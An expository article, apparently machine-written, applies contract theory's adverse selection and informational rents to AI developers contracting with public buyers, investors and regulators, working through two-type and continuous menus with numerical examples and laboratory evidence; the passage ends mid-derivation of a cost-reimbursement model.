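# Adverse selection and informational rents in contracts with AI developers

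## Who knows what when an AI developer is hired, funded or regulated

Adverse selection is the problem that arises when one side of a contract holds private information before either side signs. The name comes from insurance, where people who know they are ill are the most eager to buy a policy. Economists now use it for almost any deal in which one party knows its own costs or abilities and the other has to guess. Contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how such parties set terms, shows that the better-informed side can usually get more than the least it would have accepted. Economists call the excess an informational rent. AI developers are an obvious case for the theory, since a developer that has trained a large model generally knows more than any customer about what the model can do, what it would cost to improve, and how it fails.

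The principal is the side that offers the contract or sets the rule. The agent is the side that does the work, which here always means the AI developer as a company, not the software "agents" that such companies sell. In the textbook *The Theory of Incentives I*, Laffont and Martimort (2001) argue that contracting becomes difficult only when the parties want different things and the agent also knows something the principal does not. A developer that wanted exactly what its customer wanted would have no reason to hide anything, and a customer that knew everything could write a contract that controlled what the developer did, however much their interests differed.

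A developer's type (written θ) is what it privately knows about itself. Developers differ in many ways, but the simplest models reduce these differences to one number, the cost of producing a unit of work to a given standard. For example, a developer whose model already reads handwriting well can reach the required accuracy with little further effort, so its cost is lower than that of a developer who needs months. Cost also partly captures likely harm, because a developer whose model tends to misbehave has to spend more on making it safe. But the most capable developer may also have built the most dangerous system. The principal does not know the developer's type, but the standard model assumes that it knows how probable each type is, which is a strong assumption for a technology this new.

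The allocation (q) is what the developer has to do, such as an amount of work, a scale of deployment or a level of safety effort. The transfer (t) is the payment from principal to developer. In the basic model a court can check both. The developer's outside option is what it would get by refusing the deal, and it will refuse any offer that leaves it worse off. Laffont and Martimort set the outside option at zero for convenience, an assumption they call debatable. In their model, the developer first learns its type, then the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the developer accepts or refuses, and if it accepts, the two sides carry out the contract.

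### Three relationships

When a public agency buys an AI system, the agency is the principal, the price is the transfer, and the allocation is the quantity and quality of the service. For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's auditor, reviewed thirteen purchases in depth and interviewed officials at five agencies. Officials at all five found AI costs hard to determine. The Army sought targeting software for a new infantry combat vehicle and rejected proposals that priced licences at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year on top of the price of the vehicles. A buyer has trouble telling whether a price like that reflects what the software costs to supply or what the vendor thinks the buyer will pay.

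The usual remedy for this is to examine the vendor's books, but that is often not possible with AI. Federal rules generally exempt commercial products from the requirement that officials obtain certified cost or pricing data, and AI tools can count as commercial. The Defense Department has also used "other transaction agreements", which mostly fall outside the ordinary procurement regulations and may lack the clauses that let officials examine a contractor's costs. In July 2025 it signed four with leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million.

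Capability is no easier to observe than cost. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO they had struggled to set criteria for choosing between vendors because they had too few technical experts, and officials at the government's standards institute said that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist. According to *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a paper on early warning systems that vendors control, companies also invoke trade secrecy to keep algorithms, training data and decision logic from public buyers. So agencies rely largely on what vendors tell them, as *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) notes. But the White House budget office encourages agencies to test a system before they award the contract, and advises them to run any independent evaluation on data the vendor cannot access.

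An investor or cloud company that funds a lab supplies money and computing power, and the allocation is the scale of what the lab builds with them. The lab knows how its latest training run went, how much computing power the next model will need, and what its unreleased models can do. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but, citing cybersecurity risks, gave access to only about forty technology firms, according to Mint's *$40 Billion from Google. $25 Billion from Amazon*. Nearly everyone else had to rely on reports of what it could do.

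Backers can see a lab's commercial results, and recent deals rely on them. ITPro's *Google once again ramps up funding for Anthropic* reported that Google committed $10 billion to Anthropic upfront and a further $30 billion if the company reached performance milestones. In the same month, Amazon committed $5 billion, with another $20 billion tied to "certain commercial milestones". Anthropic had not publicly explained Google's milestones, so outsiders can't tell whether they concern revenue, technical ability or something else. Cloud companies can see some of the commercial evidence directly. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), an account of company filings, sales through cloud providers' marketplaces made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The same filings describe Amazon, Google and Microsoft as both cloud providers to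 Anthropic and competitors, and a lab has reason to keep technical details from a backer that sells a rival model.

These deals also fit poorly with the assumption that the principal dictates terms. Google invested at a valuation of $350 billion while, according to Mint, some venture capital firms were floating valuations as high as $800 billion. A developer with offers like those has a very good outside option, so its backers have to offer terms that compete with it.

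A regulator that sets conditions for releasing a model is a third kind of principal. It usually pays the developer nothing, so fees, fines and the profit from being allowed to sell take the place of the transfer. The allocation is the level of safety effort or the scale of deployment that the rule allows. Because developers keep their datasets, model architectures, weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and training procedures private, *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) treats regulation as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who respond to them strategically.

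Regulators can learn much more about an AI system once it is on the market, because users, independent researchers, journalists and competitors all produce evidence about it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, looked at models that companies run only in-house, often with fewer safeguards, and found that regulators could not independently establish which such systems existed, what they could do or how staff used them. They compared the European Union's AI Act with two state laws and a federal bill in the United States. California's law requires developers to submit confidential summaries of risk, without the underlying test data, and to report serious incidents within fifteen days. New York's law also requires only summaries and sets the deadline for reporting incidents at 72 hours. The federal bill would let officials demand code, data and weights, but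 they would first have to know which company to ask.

### Hidden knowledge and hidden action

Suppose a benefits agency wants software that reads claim forms. One bidder has already built something similar for an insurer and knows that the job will take a few weeks of adjustment. The situation is one of adverse selection, because the bidder knew this before the tender opened and the agency cannot see it. Laffont and Martimort remark that "hidden knowledge" would be a better name, since the bad selection of customers or suppliers is only one possible result, but the older term is still the standard one.

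Suppose the agency has signed, and the developer has promised to watch the software for "drift", the gradual loss of reliability as the forms change. The agency gets a monthly accuracy figure but does not see whether anyone at the company is watching. This is moral hazard, in which the principal cannot observe what the agent does after signing. The agency cannot work out the developer's effort from the accuracy figure, because a fall may come from neglect or from a redesigned form that would have caused errors however careful the engineers were.

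Laffont and Martimort recall an early example of moral hazard, a complaint Adam Smith recorded about French tenant farmers who split their harvest with the landlord but used the landlord's cattle for carting, where they could keep all the profit. A lab does much the same when it accepts computing credits for safety testing and quietly spends some of them on training its next product.

The two problems often occur together, and a principal who sees only a poor result cannot tell a weak developer from a lazy one. Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang (2020), in *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection*, studied this case, where the principal observes the outcome but neither the agent's type nor its action. With a single known type, a computer can find the best contract efficiently. They proved that with many possible types, even getting arbitrarily close to the best contract is computationally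 intractable in general, on the usual assumptions of complexity theory. This is one reason economists tend to study the two problems separately. Adverse selection alone raises most of the questions about what a developer's private knowledge is worth.

### Playing down ability and playing it up

The main concern in adverse selection theory is that a developer will hide how easily it can do a job, whereas most people who worry about AI companies' honesty worry about boasting. A bidder that could finish the claims software in a few weeks does best by letting the agency believe the job is hard, because the agency will then pay what the job would cost a struggling developer. The difference between that payment and the bidder's own cost is its informational rent. The bidder can earn this rent without lying. If the agency offers one contract meant for abler developers and another meant for less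 able ones, the abler developer can choose the second.

An AI developer can praise its model to investors and, in the same week, tell a customer that a job will be difficult, because the first claim is about the model and the second is about the cost of that job. The incentive to exaggerate costs is stronger with regulators. A developer that could add a safeguard cheaply gains from claiming it would be prohibitively expensive if that is likely to lead to a milder rule.

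A weak developer, by contrast, overstates its ability in order to get the contract at all. In the textbook model this lie loses money, because the contract specifies the work and a court can check that the developer has done it. The weak developer would have to do the work at its own higher cost for a price that suits an abler rival. Laffont and Martimort can therefore concentrate on the able agent that claims to be inefficient.

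This argument depends on the agency being able to check whether the claims software meets the standard. If it cannot, the weak developer can deliver something worse, at a cost it can afford, and keep the money. GAO describes how this protection can be missing. The Defense Department first funded Maven, its AI programme for analysing imagery, without well-defined requirements, and officials later found that they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. The fault lay in the loose drafting, which a weak developer with a good sales pitch could exploit. Buyers do not fully correct for this danger themselves. In the experiment behind *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), people choosing among AI systems whose quality they could not see relied on them too much when bad systems were common and too little when bad ones were rare.

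How far the theory applies to an AI contract depends partly on how well the principal can check what it receives. If the principal can check, the lie that costs it money is an able developer understating its ability. If it cannot, it also has to worry that a weak developer will overstate its ability, and even a well-designed payment scheme will not help much if nobody can tell whether the developer has earned the payment.

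### Why a principal might ask for too little

Suppose the agency can check the work and has to decide how many kinds of claim form the software should handle. The efficient number is the one at which adding another kind would cost the developer exactly as much as it would be worth to the agency. An agency that knew its developer's costs would ask for that number and pay those costs.

An agency hiring an AI developer to handle its forms does not know how able the developer is. Suppose each kind of form takes an able developer one month of an engineer's time and a less able developer two. Suppose also that the efficient number of kinds for the less able developer is twenty. If the agency offers two months' wages per kind for twenty kinds, the less able developer breaks even, but an able one can take the same offer and keep twenty months' wages as profit. To persuade the able developer to take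 a larger job at a lower price per kind, the agency would have to leave it at least that much profit.

The able developer earns its excess on every form in the smaller contract, so the agency can reduce the excess by shortening that contract. If the agency cuts the less able developer's job from twenty kinds of form to fifteen, an able developer gains only fifteen months' wages by posing as less able, and the agency can offer it the larger job for five months' wages less. When the developer really is less able, the agency loses five kinds of form that were worth having. These were the least useful five, though, and the last of them was worth barely more than it cost. Dropping that one loses the agency almost nothing when the developer is less able, and saves a month's wages when the developer is able. Each further cut loses more than the one before, and the agency stops when the expected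 loss from dropping another form equals the expected saving.

Economists call such a cut a downward distortion. The agency and the struggling developer could both gain from adding the missing forms, but the agency leaves them out because offering the longer contract would oblige it to overpay a developer that isn't struggling. How much the agency should cut depends on how likely it is to face a struggling developer. If it is almost sure that it does, it has little reason to cut, because it would nearly always give up useful work to avoid an overpayment it would rarely make.

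## How a buyer trades efficiency against rent: two kinds of developer

How much the benefits agency should shorten the struggling developer's contract depends on what the forms are worth to the agency, how much the two kinds of developer differ in cost, and how often the agency expects to meet each kind. Laffont and Martimort derive the answer in the second chapter of their textbook for an agent whose cost can take only two values, a case they use through most of the book. The derivation needs little mathematics beyond the slope of a curve.

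### What the agency would do if it knew

The abler developer has a low cost per unit of work, θ_L, and the less able developer has a high cost, θ_H. The difference between them is Δθ, and ν is the share of developers that are abler. The agency values q units of work at S(q). The slope S'(q) is roughly the value to the agency of one more unit, and it falls as q rises because the agency automates its most useful forms first.

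As an example, let q be the number of kinds of claim form, and let money be in units of $100,000. The agency values q kinds at 10q − q²/2, so one more kind is worth about 10 − q. Each kind costs a more able developer 2 and a less able developer 4. The two types are equally likely, and either would earn zero if it refused the contract.

The efficient number of kinds is therefore eight for the abler developer, where 10 − 8 = 2, and six for the less able one, where 10 − 6 = 4. If the agency knew its developer's costs, it would pay no more than those costs, which are 16 for eight kinds and 24 for six. Eight kinds are worth 48 to the agency and leave it 32 after payment, while six are worth 42 and leave it 18. Its expected payoff is the average of the two, 25.

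If the agency does not know the developer's costs and lets it choose between these two contracts, the abler developer takes the one meant for the less able developer. That contract pays 24 for six kinds of form, which cost the abler developer only 12, so it keeps 12, whereas the contract meant for it would leave it nothing. Both kinds of developer therefore choose the smaller job, and the agency gets 18 either way.

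### The constraints that bind

Let (q_L, t_L) be the amount of work and the payment meant for the abler developer, and (q_H, t_H) those meant for the less able one. Each developer will accept the contract meant for it only if the menu satisfies four constraints:

- Participation, abler developer: t_L − θ_L·q_L ≥ 0
- Participation, less able developer: t_H − θ_H·q_H ≥ 0
- Incentive, abler developer: t_L − θ_L·q_L ≥ t_H − θ_L·q_H
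- Incentive, less able developer: t_H − θ_H·q_H ≥ t_L − θ_H·q_L

The participation constraints ensure that each developer does at least as well by accepting its contract as by refusing it. The incentive constraints ensure that each developer does at least as well with its own contract as with the one meant for the other.

Only two of the four constraints limit the agency. The abler developer will always take part, because it can do the less able developer's job at lower cost and so would profit from any contract on which the less able developer breaks even. The less able developer is unlikely to want a larger job at a price that suits a rival with lower costs, though the agency has to check this once it has chosen the amounts.

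That leaves the less able developer's participation constraint and the abler developer's incentive constraint. Both bind, meaning they hold with equality in the agency's best menu. If the less able developer earned more than zero, the agency could lower t_H, which would also make the smaller contract less tempting to the abler developer. If the abler developer strictly preferred its own contract, the agency could lower t_L.

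The agency pays the less able developer its costs, t_H = θ_H·q_H. The more able developer could take this contract, spend only θ_L·q_H, and keep the difference, Δθ·q_H. Its own contract must leave it as much, so the agency covers its costs and adds an informational rent of Δθ·q_H.

The amount of work the abler developer does not affect this rent. A leading lab's profit on the claims software depends on how much work the agency would have given a much weaker firm, even if no weaker firm ever bids.

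### The best menu

With these payments, the agency's expected payoff is

ν[S(q_L) − θ_L·q_L] + (1 − ν)[S(q_H) − θ_H·q_H] − ν·Δθ·q_H

The two bracketed terms make up the expected surplus from the work, and the last term is the expected rent. The agency wants a large surplus and a small rent, and it has only q_L and q_H left to choose.

The abler developer's amount, q_L, appears only in the first bracket, so the agency sets it at the efficient level, where S'(q_L) = θ_L. Raising q_H by one unit adds S'(q_H) − θ_H to the surplus when the developer is less able, which happens with probability 1 − ν. It also adds Δθ to the rent when the developer is abler, which happens with probability ν. The agency stops where the expected gain equals the expected cost, and dividing both by 1 − ν gives

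S'(q_H) = θ_H + [ν/(1 − ν)]Δθ

The right-hand side is the less able developer's virtual cost, which is its true cost plus the extra rent the abler developer earns when the less able one does another unit of work. An agency that replaced true costs with virtual costs could otherwise plan as if it had full information.

In the example, ν/(1 − ν) is 1, so the virtual cost is 4 + 2 = 6. The agency buys kinds of form from the less able developer until the next is worth 6, which happens at four kinds, and pays 16 for them. The abler developer's rent is 2 × 4 = 8, so it gets 24 for its eight kinds. Cutting the smaller contract from six kinds to five raises the agency's expected payoff from 19 to 19.75, and cutting it to four raises the payoff to 20. Cutting it to three would lower the payoff to 19.75.

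The less able developer would not take the larger job, because eight kinds of form would cost it 32 and the agency pays 24, a loss of 8. Laffont and Martimort show that the less able developer's incentive constraint holds whenever the abler developer's amount is at least as large as its own. But if the agency did not check delivery, a less able developer could pass off four kinds of form as eight, spend 16, collect 24 and keep 8, as much as an honest abler developer earns.

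The best menu is one of several offers the agency could make. Each contract in the table lists the kinds of form, then the payment.

| What the agency does | Abler developer | Less able developer | Abler developer's rent | Agency's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the costs | 8 for 16 | 6 for 24 | 0 | 25 |
| Offers the best menu | 8 for 24 | 4 for 16 | 8 | 20 |
| Keeps efficient amounts and pays the rent | 8 for 28 | 6 for 24 | 12 | 19 |
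| Offers one contract to all | 6 for 24 | 6 for 24 | 12 | 18 |
| Serves only the abler developer | 8 for 16 | none | 0 | 16 |

The agency loses 5 on average, the difference between 25 and 20, because it doesn't know the costs. Of this, 4 is rent, since the agency pays a rent of 8 half the time. The remaining 1 is waste, because the two missing kinds of form would have added 2 to the surplus in the half of cases where the developer is less able.

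Offering everyone the same contract, which economists call pooling, wastes as much as the menu does in this example, but the waste falls on the abler developer's job, which covers six kinds of form instead of eight. The two approaches therefore create the same total value, and the agency gains from the menu only because it leaves the abler developer a rent of 8 instead of 12. Paying the full rent for efficient amounts of work wastes nothing. Laffont and Martimort note that someone who gave the agent's gains the same weight as the principal's would care only about efficiency. Such an official would choose to pay the full rent rather than offer the menu.

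The agency keeps the abler developer's job at its efficient size. The less able developer isn't tempted by that contract, so shrinking the job would lose useful work without saving any rent. Economists call this "efficiency at the top". *Theory of incentives* (Bourlès, 2023) illustrates this with a wine seller who cannot tell sophisticated drinkers from frugal ones. The seller makes the cheap bottle worse than it would be if frugal drinkers were the only customers, so that sophisticated drinkers will pay for the good one. The seller has no reason to make the good bottle worse, because frugal drinkers don't want it at that price.

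An agency that followed this reasoning would sign an ambitious contract with a strong AI developer and a restricted one with a weak developer. An outsider who saw only the two contracts would struggle to distinguish this from favouritism towards the leading firms.

### Why a short menu is enough

Real procurement involves questionnaires, demonstrations and rounds of negotiation. The revelation principle shows that no combination of these can beat the best menu of two fixed contracts, so long as the agency learns about the developer only from what the developer says and chooses. In any such procedure, each developer does the best it can for itself. The abler developer ends up with some amount of work and some payment, and the less able developer ends up with another pair. The agency could offer these two results as a menu from the start. Neither developer would want to switch to the other's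 contract, since each could have obtained it in the original procedure by behaving as the other did, and preferred not to.

According to *Asymmetric information and economic institutions*, the Nobel Prize's explainer on the 2007 economics prize, the philosopher Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the revelation principle in 1973, and Roger Myerson later developed it in its greatest generality. Laffont and Martimort report that the name first appeared in Baron and Myerson's *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (1982), which lets prices and subsidies depend on the cost that the firm reports. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* applies the principle to AI, with a regulator as the designer of the rules and model providers as the agents.

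Under the principle, developers tell the truth when the terms make it at least as profitable as lying, not simply because somebody asks. *Disclosure or Marketing?* analyses 39 completed FactSheets, forms on which vendors describe AI systems they sell to American public bodies. A vendor gains nothing by being candid about its costs on such a form if its answers don't affect the scope or price of the contract, and if they do, it will choose its answers with that in mind. With a well-designed menu of contracts, the agency doesn't need a form, because the vendor's choice reveals its costs. Bourlès points out that customers in the wine shop likewise don't have to say that they are frugal.

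The agency also doesn't have to present its offer as a menu. According to the Nobel explainer, researchers find the best direct scheme first and then "translate back" to something more realistic. In the claims example, the agency could offer a basic contract for four kinds of form at 4 each, with an option to add four more at 2 each. The abler developer would break even on the extra four and keep its profit of 8 on the basic contract. The less able developer would lose 2 on each added kind, so it would decline the option. Each developer would do the same work for the same money as under the menu. Because the abler developer gains nothing from the option, in practice the agency would pay slightly more than 2 per added kind to make sure that it accepts.

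### When the agency drops the less able developer

The smaller contract shrinks as abler developers become more common. With the example's costs and values, the agency asks a less able developer for five kinds of form when a third of developers are abler, four when half are, and two when two-thirds are. At three-quarters, the virtual cost reaches 4 + 3 × 2 = 10, the full value of even the first kind of form. At that share and above, the agency offers only one contract, eight kinds for 16, which a less able developer turns down and an abler developer accepts without earning any rent.

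The abler developer's rent shrinks as abler developers become more common, from close to 12 when they are very rare to 8 when they make up half of all developers, and eventually to zero. An abler developer therefore does best when the agency believes that few others are as able. A lab bidding for public work may want officials to think well of its own model, but it has no reason to persuade them that the job is easy for most of the industry.

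Dropping the less able developer hurts the agency when it guesses wrong. At equal odds, the agency's expected payoff is only 16, because half the time it gets no software and a payoff of zero. The model also treats having no software as neutral, which suits an optional improvement better than a system the agency needs to pay benefits on time.

Fixed costs make exclusion more likely. Laffont and Martimort show that the principal in the basic model never excludes anyone if the first units of work are valuable enough, but may do so once the agent has a fixed cost or a good outside option. Suppose that any developer must pass a security accreditation costing 9, however few forms it handles, and that the agency has to cover this. Hiring either kind of developer now yields an average of 20 − 9 = 11. Hiring only the abler kind yields 11.5, half of 32 − 9, so the agency excludes the less able developer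 even when the two kinds are equally likely. A fully informed agency would have hired that developer to handle six kinds of form, for a surplus of 9 after accreditation.

### What people offer in the laboratory

Records of real contracts rarely show what the agent privately knew, so they are a poor test of this theory, and economists have turned to experiments. Hoppe and Schmitz (2013), in *Do Sellers Offer Menus of Contracts to Separate Buyer Types?*, recruited 954 students in Cologne. In their main test, sellers acted as principals and made offers to buyers whose tastes only the buyers knew. Keen buyers valued a better good at 100 and a worse one at 40, while the others valued them at 40 and 30. A seller following the theory would offer the better good at 90 and the worse one at 30.

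Of the 104 sellers, 74 offered a menu, and 66 of those menus were priced so that self-interested buyers would each have chosen the offer meant for them. When the researchers raised the less keen buyers' value for the better good to 70, a single offer became the best choice, and most sellers switched to one. Also roughly as predicted, trades with keen buyers created about as much value as when sellers knew which kind of buyer they faced, and trades with the others created less.

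But sellers asked for far less than they should have. The average menu priced the two goods at about 58 and 23. More than a quarter of the less keen buyers who saw a menu refused to buy anything, and sellers set higher prices when a profit-maximising computer played the buyer. Sellers seem to have understood that people turn down deals that leave them almost nothing. An agency that pays a less able developer exactly its costs may also be refused, although a company has more reason than a student to accept a thin margin.

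Hoppe and Schmitz (2013), *Contracting under Incomplete Information and Social Preferences*, tested whether principals drop the less able, high-cost agent. Principals offered a wage for work worth 100 to them, which cost the agent either 20 or 80 with equal probability. A selfish principal does best to offer 20 and lose the high-cost agent. If the costs are 40 and 60, it should offer 60 and hire both. Offers averaged about 46 in the first case and 67 in the second, and high-cost agents refused 93% and 28% of the time, respectively. So principals did give up on high-cost agents when the gap was wide, though they paid more than they needed to. Cabrales, Charness and Villeval (2011), *Hidden Information, Bargaining Power, And Efficiency*, also found that people's choice of menus largely matched the theory, but participants moved towards more generous and more efficient menus over time.

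Hoppe and Schmitz told their participants the exact costs or values and odds. An agency buying AI has to guess all of these, and an error in its estimate of ν changes the contract substantially. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people understand the trade-off than that a public buyer could find the right terms.

### Sticking to terms that waste something

The best menu becomes hard to defend once the developer has chosen. If the developer picks four kinds of form for 16, the agency knows it is dealing with a less able developer, and both sides can see that two more kinds would be worth 10 to the agency and cost the developer only 8. An auditor could fairly ask why the agency refuses to buy them.

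The agency refuses to extend the small contract so that the abler developer will not choose it. Suppose the agency instead extends the contract to six kinds for 24, which still only covers the less able developer's costs. An abler developer that expects this will choose the small contract, wait for the extension and earn 12 instead of 8. The agency then receives 18 from everyone again, which is less than it would have received if it had never tried to save on the rent.

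The agency is also tempted to worsen the large contract once the abler developer has chosen it. By choosing eight kinds for 24, the developer has shown that its costs are only 16, and the agency would now like to pay 16. An abler developer that expected this would choose the small contract and keep its rent of 8. The menu works only if the agency can commit, before the developer chooses, not to improve the small contract or worsen the large one.

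Laffont and Martimort give two reasons why commitment may be easier than it looks. A producer may have to build its capacity in advance, and raising output later could then cost more than it is worth. The principal can also let the agent choose how much to produce and deliver it, so the deal is over by the time the choice reveals anything. The first reason is weak for much AI work, because a developer that has connected its model to the agency's systems can often add another kind of form quite cheaply. It is stronger where each kind needs its own labelled data or safety testing. The second reason fits a one-off delivery better than a service that runs for years, because either side can propose new terms while the service is running.

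They also argue that the waste gives a higher authority no efficiency reason to intervene, since it would lack the same information as the principal. The auditor who arrives after the developer has chosen a contract does know more than the agency did when it wrote the menu. But if auditors routinely order agencies to buy the missing forms, more able developers will learn to pick the small contract and wait for the audit.

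## Many types of developer and menus of contracts

The benefits agency has so far faced only two types of developer, but the firms that answer a real tender can have costs anywhere in a range. Laffont and Martimort remark that moving from two types to a continuous range yields few new economic insights. However, the continuous model shows what a buyer's price list should look like, and economists need it to estimate rents from real contracts.

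### How the rents add up

Suppose first that unit costs can be 2, 3 or 4, each with probability one-third, and that the agency still values q kinds of form at 10q − q²/2. Let q(c) be the number of kinds in the contract meant for a developer with cost c. The agency pays the developer with cost 4 only what its work costs. A developer with cost 3 could take the same contract and save 1 on every kind, so its own contract must leave it a rent of q(4). A developer with cost 2 could take the contract meant for cost 3, collect the rent of q(4), and save a further 1 on each of the q(3) kinds, so its rent is q(3) + q(4). In general, a developer's rent is the sum of the numbers of kinds asked of all higher-cost types, each multiplied by the cost gap between that type and the next lower-cost one.

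The developer with cost 2 could also take the smallest contract, where it would save 2 on each kind and keep 2·q(4). That is no better than q(3) + q(4) if q(3) is at least q(4). So if more able developers always get at least as much work as less able ones, the agency only has to stop each developer from taking the contract meant for the developer just below it in ability.

Adding a kind of form to the smallest contract raises the rent of both lower-cost types, who make up two-thirds of developers, but the agency gets the extra work only from the third whose cost is 4. The virtual cost of that extra kind is therefore 4 + (2/3)/(1/3) = 6. Adding a kind to the middle contract raises only the rent of developers whose cost is 2, so its virtual cost is 3 + 1 = 4. The agency asks for eight, six and four kinds and pays 26, 22 and 16, which leaves rents of 10, 4 and 0 for developers with costs of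 2, 3 and 4.

Now let the cost lie anywhere between 2 and 4. F(θ) is the share of developers whose cost is θ or lower, and the density f(θ) measures how common developers with costs close to θ are. The gap between neighbouring types shrinks to nothing, and the sum of the amounts becomes an integral:

U(θ) = ∫ q(τ) dτ, taken from τ = θ to τ = 4

U(θ) is the rent of a developer with cost θ. If the agency asks developers with cost θ for one more unit, it gains S'(q) − θ on each of them and owes 1 more to every abler developer. The gain has weight f(θ) and the extra rent has weight F(θ), so the agency stops where f(θ)[S'(q) − θ] = F(θ). Dividing by f(θ) gives

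S'(q) = θ + F(θ)/f(θ)

The right-hand side is the virtual cost for a continuous range of types, with F(θ)/f(θ) replacing the term [ν/(1 − ν)]Δθ from the two-type case. F is zero for the most able developer, who therefore again does the efficient amount of work, while every other developer does less than is efficient.

If every cost between 2 and 4 is equally likely, F(θ) is (θ − 2)/2 and f(θ) is 1/2, so F(θ)/f(θ) is θ − 2. The virtual cost is therefore 2θ − 2, and setting 10 − q equal to it gives q = 12 − 2θ, compared with the efficient amount of 10 − θ. A developer with cost θ earns a rent equal to the integral of q over costs from θ to 4, which is (4 − θ)(8 − θ).

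| Unit cost | Efficient amount | Amount the agency asks for | Payment | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 28 | 12 |
| 2.5 | 7.5 | 7 | 25.75 | 8.25 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 23 | 5 |
| 3.5 | 6.5 | 5 | 19.75 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 16 | 0 |

The agency's expected payoff is about 18.7, compared with 24.7 if it knew the costs. Of the 6 it loses, about 5.3 is rent and 0.7 is waste. With two types it lost 5, of which 4 was rent.

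In this example, every developer gets some work because the virtual cost never exceeds 6 and the first kind of form is worth 10. With a wider range of costs, the agency can end up excluding the least able developers. If costs were spread evenly between 2 and 8, the virtual cost would reach 10 at a cost of 6, and the agency would turn away the third of developers whose costs are above 6. If it knew each developer's cost, it would hire them all.

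### One price list for everyone

As with two types, the agency can replace its menu with ordinary prices, and so avoid writing a separate contract for each cost. The payment to a developer with cost θ is its rent plus its cost, which comes to 32 − θ². A developer that does q kinds of form has a cost of (12 − q)/2, so the agency can write the payment as a function of the work alone:

T(q) = 32 − (12 − q)²/4

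Written as a price list, the menu pays 16 for four kinds of form, then 3.75 for the fifth, 3.25 for the sixth, 2.75 for the seventh and 2.25 for the eighth. A developer with cost 3 adds the fifth and sixth kinds, which pay more than they cost it, and stops before the seventh, so it does six kinds for 23, as in the table. Laffont and Martimort show that this holds in general. When abler developers do strictly more work, a developer facing the price list chooses the same amount of work and earns the same money as if it had truthfully told the agency its cost.

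The menu would look to vendors like an ordinary price list with volume discounts, and any bidder could read it. It is hard to draw up because the discounts depend on F, the agency's estimate of how costs vary across developers. An agency that overestimates the number of able developers will offer too little for the small contracts and lose some firms it wanted.

A short price list can work nearly as well as a full one. If the agency offers a single contract, its best choice is six kinds for 24. Every developer accepts, and the agency's payoff is 18. If it offers a choice of five kinds for 20 or seven for 26, developers with costs below 3 take the larger job and the rest take the smaller one. The agency's expected payoff is then 18.5, which is three-quarters of the gain it would get by moving from the single contract to the full price list.

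### When the schedule has to be flat

The method fails if the virtual cost falls anywhere as θ rises, because the agency would then want to give a less able developer more work than a more able one. Economists usually rule this out by assuming that F(θ)/f(θ) never falls as θ rises, which they call the monotone hazard rate condition. The name is an analogy with survival studies, where the hazard rate is the chance that something that has lasted until now fails at this moment. Laffont and Martimort note that most standard single-peaked distributions satisfy the condition.

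If the distribution of developers' costs has two peaks, virtual cost may not rise with actual cost. Suppose that half of all developers have a cost of 2, a tenth have a cost of 3 and the remaining four-tenths have a cost of 4. Few developers are in the middle, so giving them a smaller job loses little expected surplus, and it lowers the rent of the more able half. The middle type's virtual cost is 3 + 0.5/0.1 = 8, and the least able type's is 4 + 0.6/0.4 = 5.5. If the agency set each type's job separately, it would ask the middle type for two kinds of form and the least able type for four and a half.

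No payments can make that work. The middle developer could take the larger job and keep 4.5, so the agency would have to pay it 10.5 for its two kinds. But two kinds cost the least able developer only 8, so it would take the smaller job too. The best the agency can do is to give both the same contract and set its size by their average virtual cost, weighted by how common each type is. The average is 6, which gives four kinds for 16. The most able developer still does eight kinds for 24. The menu is the same as with only two types, except that the middle developer gets the least able developer's contract and earns 4 because the job costs it that much less.

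When developers' costs vary over a continuous range, the agency assigns the same amount to every developer within some interval of costs. Economists call this "ironing" because it flattens the part of the schedule where the amount would otherwise rise with cost. The value of the last unit equals the average virtual cost over the interval, and the interval ends where the flat part meets the rest of the schedule. An AI market could easily call for ironing if a few leading labs can do a job cheaply, many ordinary contractors find it expensive, and hardly any firms fall in between. A public buyer in such a market would not design a separate contract for the firms in between.

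### A regulator that also cares about profit

The agency in the example counts every dollar of rent as a loss. A government may not, for instance if the developer employs its citizens or if it wants a domestic AI industry. Baron and Myerson gave their regulator a weighted sum of consumers' gains and the firm's profit to maximise. Let the weight on profit be α, between 0 and 1. A dollar of rent then costs the regulator only 1 − α, because it takes a dollar from consumers and gives the firm a dollar that the regulator values at α. The condition for the amount of work becomes

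S'(q) = θ + (1 − α)F(θ)/f(θ)

At α = 0 this is the agency's own rule. At α = 1 the extra term disappears and every developer does the efficient amount. In the claims example, the least able developer does four kinds of form at α = 0, five at α = 1/2 and six at α = 1, while the most able developer's rent rises from 12 to 13 to 14. A regulator that puts more weight on developers' profits therefore gets closer to the efficient amount of work, but leaves more profit with the most able developers. In Baron and Myerson's model the regulator can pay subsidies, which most AI regulators cannot do.

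### When the buyer can see the costs

So far the agency has never seen what the work cost. But many public buyers can demand invoices, and in 1986 Laffont and Jean Tirole published a model of how a buyer should use them. *Payoff implications of incentive contracting* (Garrett, 2021) uses a simplified version. The developer has an innate cost θ, which is what a fixed job would cost if it made no attempt to economise. It can cut the recorded cost to θ − e by making an effort e, which imposes a burden ψ(e) in trouble or in expenses it cannot bill. The buyer sees only the recorded cost, so it can't tell whether a $2 million bill came from an able developer that was careless or a less able one that worked hard.

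Under a fixed-price contract the developer keeps everything it saves, so it makes the efficient effort, cutting costs until saving another dollar would take a dollar's worth of effort. Under cost reimbursement it has no reason to save anything. A contract can also fall between the two by paying a fee plus a share of the recorded cost.

The able developer's rent arises much as before. A developer whose innate cost is one dollar lower than another's can match the other's recorded cost with one dollar less effort. Its rent therefore grows with the effort that the buyer asks of less able developers, and the buyer asks them for less effort than would be efficient in order to shrink it. The buyer's best rule is

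1 = ψ'(e) + [F(θ)/f(θ)]ψ''(e)

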